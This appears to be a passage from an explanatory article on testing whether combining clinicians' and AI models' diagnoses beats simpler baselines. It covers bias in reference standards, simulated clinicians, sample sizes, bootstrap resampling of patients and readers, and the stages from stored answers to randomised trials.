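This example is about treatment, but many disagreements are about whether a finding is present. Past cases do show who is right more often on that question, and a patient with a missed pneumothorax gains nothing from an unresolved disagreement. This seems a good reason to give the AI's answer weight, but it favours a fused score over simple deference, since fusion follows the AI only as far as its record on that label justifies. Accountability remains a problem, although a clinician overruled under Bayes' rule can at least explain the result from the model's probability and their own error rates, which is much harder with a trained gating network.

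Letting clinicians overrule the fused score brings back the problems of mental combination and adds another, because the fused score already includes the clinician's first answer. When a radiologist says "yes" and feels confirmed by a high fused score, part of that confirmation comes from their own answer.

Sending every disagreement to a second physician would be expensive when there are many labels. If the clinician and the model disagree on 3% of decisions for each of 14 labels, and the disagreements are unrelated, 35% of X-rays will have at least one. It makes more sense to send only the disagreements where the fused result contradicts the clinician and an error would do serious harm. The software should request the second opinion automatically, because the veterinary radiologists who had answered first were less inclined to ask for one. The second physician should read the image before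 seeing either earlier answer.

For the remaining cases, a workable rule is to let clinicians overrule the fused score but ask them for a reason the formula could not have taken into account, such as an earlier scan or something the patient said. "I still don't see it" does not qualify, because the score already includes the clinician's first "no". The hospital can then compare these decisions with the reference standard, label by label, to find out whether overruling the score makes the diagnoses more accurate.

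## Testing whether the combination is better

A combination is worth using only if it does better than a simpler alternative. To test this, a hospital needs answers from the clinician, the model and the combination on the same patients, and a reference standard that favours none of them. It should fix every weight and threshold before looking at the test cases.

### Five comparisons

| Baseline | What follows if the combination doesn't beat it |
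|---|---|
| Clinician alone | the model isn't helping |
| Model alone | the clinician's reading isn't helping |
| The better of the two for each label | a fixed list of who decides which label is enough |
| Simple average | learned weights and gates are unnecessary |
| Two clinicians | a colleague could replace the model |

The third comparison is easy to forget. Suppose that on 1,000 X-rays a radiologist makes 60 errors on fractures and 20 on nodules, while a model makes 20 on fractures and 60 on nodules. A combination that makes 25 errors on each label makes 50 in total. That is fewer than the 80 either judge makes alone, but more than the 40 there would be if the model decided all the fractures and the radiologist all the nodules.

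The hospital should use cases outside the test set to choose the better judge for each label, the clinician or the AI. If it uses the test cases, it will sometimes choose a judge who was just lucky on them, and the combination will be compared against an inflated score. The simple average also needs a threshold tuned on cases outside the test set, because at a threshold of 0.5 it just repeats the clinician's yes or no.

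### How often combinations lose

In published experiments, the model alone has often been the hardest baseline to beat. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, many outside medicine. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure was Hedges' g, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results.

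People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, in one experiment the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less often than the AI alone.

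In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The losses are therefore evidence about people who combine answers in their heads. A formula that merges two independent answers could do better.

More recent results look similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person was needed. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical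 studies and found that teams rarely outperformed both the person and the AI working alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show how to find out why a combination wins or loses. Assume that when the two judges agree, the final answer is the one they agree on. Then only the disagreements matter:

- The combination beats the model if the clinician is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final answer follows the clinician.
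- It beats the clinician if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final answer follows the model.

They counted these cases in seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Two of the studies show the contrast:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone, right | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone, right | 80% | 73% |
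| Final answer, right | 77% | 80% |
| Clinician kept their own answer and was right | 202 of 440 (46%) | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Clinician switched to the AI's answer and was right | 46 of 67 (69%) | 827 of 1,367 (60%) |

The knee radiologists improved slightly on their own results, but they overruled the AI too often to match it. In three of the seven studies, the combination was more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in those three, though only slightly in one, and the AI was more accurate in the other four. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in 2024. A hospital can make the same counts for a fusion formula, taking each label separately.

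### When the clinician helped to set the reference standard

A clinician has an unfair advantage if their reading helped decide which answer counts as true. This may have happened in two of the collections used to test CentaurMD. According to Zhang and colleagues, the NIH chest X-ray collection has 13,080 annotations for 4,375 images, or about three per image, and a consensus of three radiologists set the labels. The readings that Zhang and colleagues scored may therefore be the panel's first answers. The cardiologists who annotated the Brazilian ECGs also set the final labels.

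The effect can be large. Suppose a majority vote of three radiologists sets the reference standard for some difficult X-rays, half of which show the disease. Each radiologist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often a judge matches the majority.

| Judge's true accuracy | Measured accuracy, on the panel | Measured accuracy, not on the panel |
|---|---|---|
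| 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 50% (guessing) | 66% | 50% |

A panel member differs from the majority only when both colleagues disagree with them. A model that is as good as the panel members therefore appears 10 percentage points worse. A panel member who guessed every answer would still score 66%, because their guess would decide every case on which the other two disagree with each other.

The error also affects the fusion formula. With the measured 84%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 5.3 after the clinician's "yes", when the correct factor is 4. This shifts the fused answer towards the clinician's, and so towards the reference standard. As a result, the fused answer looks better compared with the model than it is.

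The best remedy is to keep the readers who set the reference standard separate from those being scored. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* uses X-ray data in which eight radiologists read every image. The majority vote of five set the reference standard, and only the other three were scored. A hospital with only three readers can score each one on the cases where the other two agree. In the example, this leaves 68% of the X-rays, and a radiologist and an equally good model both score 76%. But this method excludes many of the hardest cases, so an independent test such as a CT scan is better where one is available.

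### When the reference standard changes the winner

A panel with no such overlap can still favour one judge because of the information it uses. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, radiologists labelled 650 examinations from Cambridge University Hospitals twice, once from the image alone and once from the written report alone. They labelled 165 cases of atelectasis from the images but did not confirm 123 of them from the reports. They labelled 148 cases of consolidation from the reports but did not confirm 93 of them from the images.

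This changed which models looked best. For pleural effusion, the models ranked almost identically under the two sets of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among the vision-language models that the team had fine-tuned, which included several of the strongest models.

Comparisons between clinicians and models probably have the same problem. Labels based on the image alone favour a model that sees only the image, while labels taken from reports favour a clinician who knows the patient's history, because the report's author often knew it too. For a diagnosis such as pneumonia, which depends partly on the history, the panel should see the history and any later test results. If only one kind of label is available, the hospital should say whether it is likely to favour the clinician or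 the model.

### Why simulated clinicians are too easy to correct

Some datasets, such as the retinal images used to test CentaurMD, do not include individual clinicians' answers, so researchers simulate a clinician, for instance by changing some of the true labels at random. These random errors are as common on easy images as on hard ones, whereas real clinicians make most of their errors on hard images, where the model is also less accurate.

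An invented example with 1,000 images shows how much this matters. In each column, the clinician makes 100 errors and the model makes 150. Their errors are independent within the easy group and within the hard group.

| | Random errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's errors on 800 easy images | 80 | 40 |
| Clinician's errors on 200 hard images | 20 | 60 |
| Model's errors on easy images | 60 | 60 |
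| Model's errors on hard images | 90 | 90 |
| Images that both get wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Errors if the better judge decides each group | 80 | 100 |

With random errors, giving the model the easy images and the clinician the hard ones cuts the errors from 100 to 80. This split doesn't help when the errors are clustered, because the clinician is then more accurate than the model on both groups of images. The clinician's overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so a simulation that matches a real clinician's accuracy can still be wrong about whether the split helps.

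*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and machine errors when it analyses how much a team can gain, and a simulation should do the same. For example, the simulation could make errors more likely on images on which real readers disagreed, then repeat the test with different amounts of overlap between human and machine errors. The experiments with ActiveHAI also suggest caution about simulated results, since it gained less with real doctors than with simulated ones.

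### Seven errors or one

The most impressive result for CentaurMD is on the ECGs, where the published error rate is 0.0067 for the clinician and 0.0015 for the combination. With six labels, the 827 recordings give 4,962 decisions. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many of these they used for testing, and the number makes a big difference:

| | All 827 ECGs | A held-out fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Label decisions | 4,962 | about 990 |
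| Clinician's errors | about 33 | about 7 |
| Errors with Bayes' rule | about 13 | about 3 |
| CentaurMD's errors | about 7 | 1 or 2 |

On all 827 recordings, seven errors would give a rate of 0.0014 and eight would give 0.0016. The published 0.0015 must therefore come from a smaller test set or from an average over several runs.

A sign test measures how likely such counts are to arise by chance. It compares the number of the clinician's errors that the combination corrected with the number of new errors it introduced. If the combination were no better than the clinician, each change would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. For the full collection, the least favourable possibility is 33 corrections and 7 new errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. For a held-out fifth, the probability of so uneven a result is between 3% and 18%, depending on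 how many errors the clinician and the combination share. CentaurMD's lead over Bayes' rule could be due to chance even on the full collection, where the probability of so uneven a result could be as high as 26%.

Results for single labels are weaker still, since a held-out fifth would have only two or three of the 13 patients with atrial fibrillation.

A hospital can use the same reasoning to work out how many patients a test needs. If the combination corrects two errors for each one it introduces, about 70 changed decisions give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the combination changes 3% of the decisions on a label, the test needs about 2,300 patients.

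Showing that the combination finds more disease is much harder, because only patients with the disease count. If the combination changes the answer for 10% of patients with a pneumothorax, the test needs 700 such patients. Pneumothorax occurs in 2.2% of patients, so finding 700 cases would take about 32,000 ordinary patients. Most tests will therefore have to include extra cases of the disease. With 14 labels, there is also about a 50% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference by luck (if the labels are independent), so the hospital should name its most important labels in advance.

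### Resampling patients and readers

The sign test treats every decision as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A single blurred X-ray can cause errors on several labels, and a radiologist who tends to overlook fractures will do so in many patients. The bootstrap, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data, can allow for both:

1. Draw patients at random until there are as many as in the original test. The same patient can come up more than once. Keep all of a patient's labels together.
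2. Draw readers in the same way.
3. Keep the readings that belong to both a drawn patient and a drawn reader, and count repeats as often as they came up.
4. For each label, calculate the difference in errors between the combination and each baseline.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* resampled only patients, which is suitable for comparing models. When clinicians are involved, failing to resample readers as well can change the conclusion. Suppose five radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays for one label, and fusion changes 5% of their answers. Accuracy rises by 3, 2 and 2 percentage points for three of them and falls by 1 point for each of the other two, an average gain of 1 point. Resampling single decisions gives an interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 points, which looks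 like a clear gain. Resampling readers gives an interval of about −0.5 to 2.5 points, which includes zero and is probably still too narrow because there are only five readers.

Tests often include far fewer clinicians than patients. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies with a total of more than 2,500 patients but only 50 dermatologists. If a test includes only one clinician, resampling cannot show whether the result applies to other clinicians.

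### Does the clinician add information?

On some labels, the clinician's answer may add nothing useful to the model's score. In that case, no formula for combining them can improve on a well-calibrated model. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* provides a test for this, which finds patients who look the same to the model and checks whether the clinician can tell which of them have the disease.

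With a single model, a hospital could group the X-rays whose score for a nodule is between 0.20 and 0.25. For a whole set of models, the paper calls a group S indistinguishable if every model f in the set satisfies:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the patient's data, Y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not, Cov is the covariance, and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, every model's output is at most weakly related to the disease. If the clinician's answers are clearly related to it, they add information. The paper also proves that, within each group, a simple regression on the clinician's answer has a squared error lower than that of any model in the set by at least 4 × (covariance of the clinician's answer and Y)² − 2α.

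The team applied the test to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms. All eight labelled the same 148 X-rays as positive for atelectasis. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not.

| Judge | Found, of 106 | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Right, of 148 | Had atelectasis despite a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
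| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 29 of 49 (59%) |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The radiologists did add information. In this group, 72% of patients had atelectasis, but among those a radiologist marked "no", the share was between 47% and 59%. But if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, following radiologist 1 or 3 prevents only one error in 148 patients, and following radiologist 2 causes nine more errors. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the answer should stay "yes" whatever the radiologist says. The "no" would be more useful for deciding who gets a CT scan first.

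Results were similar for pleural effusion and consolidation, but there were too few cases to be sure about cardiomegaly and edema. These groups were based on the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, so patients in the same group may have had quite different scores. A hospital should group patients by score, or it may credit the clinician with information already in the model's score.

A judge can pass this test despite being less accurate than the model. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2% of the time. Yet among photographs that the algorithm scored alike, people's guesses helped to predict which groups had succeeded.

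A quicker check is to fit a logistic regression for each label, predicting the disease from the clinician's answer and the logit of the model's score. If the coefficient on the clinician's answer is close to zero and its confidence interval is narrow, the model's score alone is probably enough to decide that label.

### From stored answers to a trial

A hospital can test a fusion formula on stored answers before it changes anything for patients, provided that the clinicians gave them without seeing the model's output. The next stages cost more but come closer to real use:

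| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | whether the formula beats the five baselines | how clinicians react to the fused result |
| Multi-reader study | how many clinicians' answers change on the same cases | how they behave when patients depend on them |
| Silent run on new patients | whether the scores still hold for current scanners and patients | whether anyone benefits |
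| Randomised trial | whether patients or workloads benefit | why, unless the trial also stores each separate answer |

The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) includes a simulation by Ng and colleagues, who used stored readings of more than 280,000 mammograms to test a rule for second readings. If the AI agreed with the first radiologist, it counted as the second reader. If not, another radiologist read the mammogram. The rule cut radiologists' second readings by up to 87% without making screening less accurate. The simulation could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew they were settling a disagreement.

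In a multi-reader study of prostate cancer, 61 readers assessed 360 MRI examinations. AI raised their sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. These figures compare readers with and without AI, so they don't show whether readers using AI did better than the AI alone.

A multi-reader study of fusion should include enough cases where the fused result is wrong. In a mammography study in the same review, trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when the AI was wrong. A test in which the system happens to make few mistakes would miss the risk that readers follow them.

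Trials that measure patient outcomes are much less common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients or health systems.

The Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 is a good example of such a test for one disease. It compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, in about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant even in a trial this large. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

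The comparison includes the two-clinician baseline, which matters most to a screening programme that already pays for two readings, but it doesn't show whether radiologists with AI are better than AI alone.

A trial of label-by-label fusion could randomly assign X-rays to an ordinary reading or to a reading followed by the fused result. If the software stores the model's score and the clinician's first answer in both groups, the hospital can calculate most of the other baselines without adding groups. But radiologists might learn from the fused results and read the ordinary X-rays differently. Randomly assigning whole weeks or departments instead of individual X-rays would reduce this problem but require more patients.

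The trial also needs a way to find diseases that the clinician, the model and the combination all miss. If only patients with a positive result get a CT scan, a pneumothorax that all three miss will never count as an error. The hospital could have a panel review a random one in 20 of the X-rays for which all three results were negative, and count each disease it finds as 20 missed cases.
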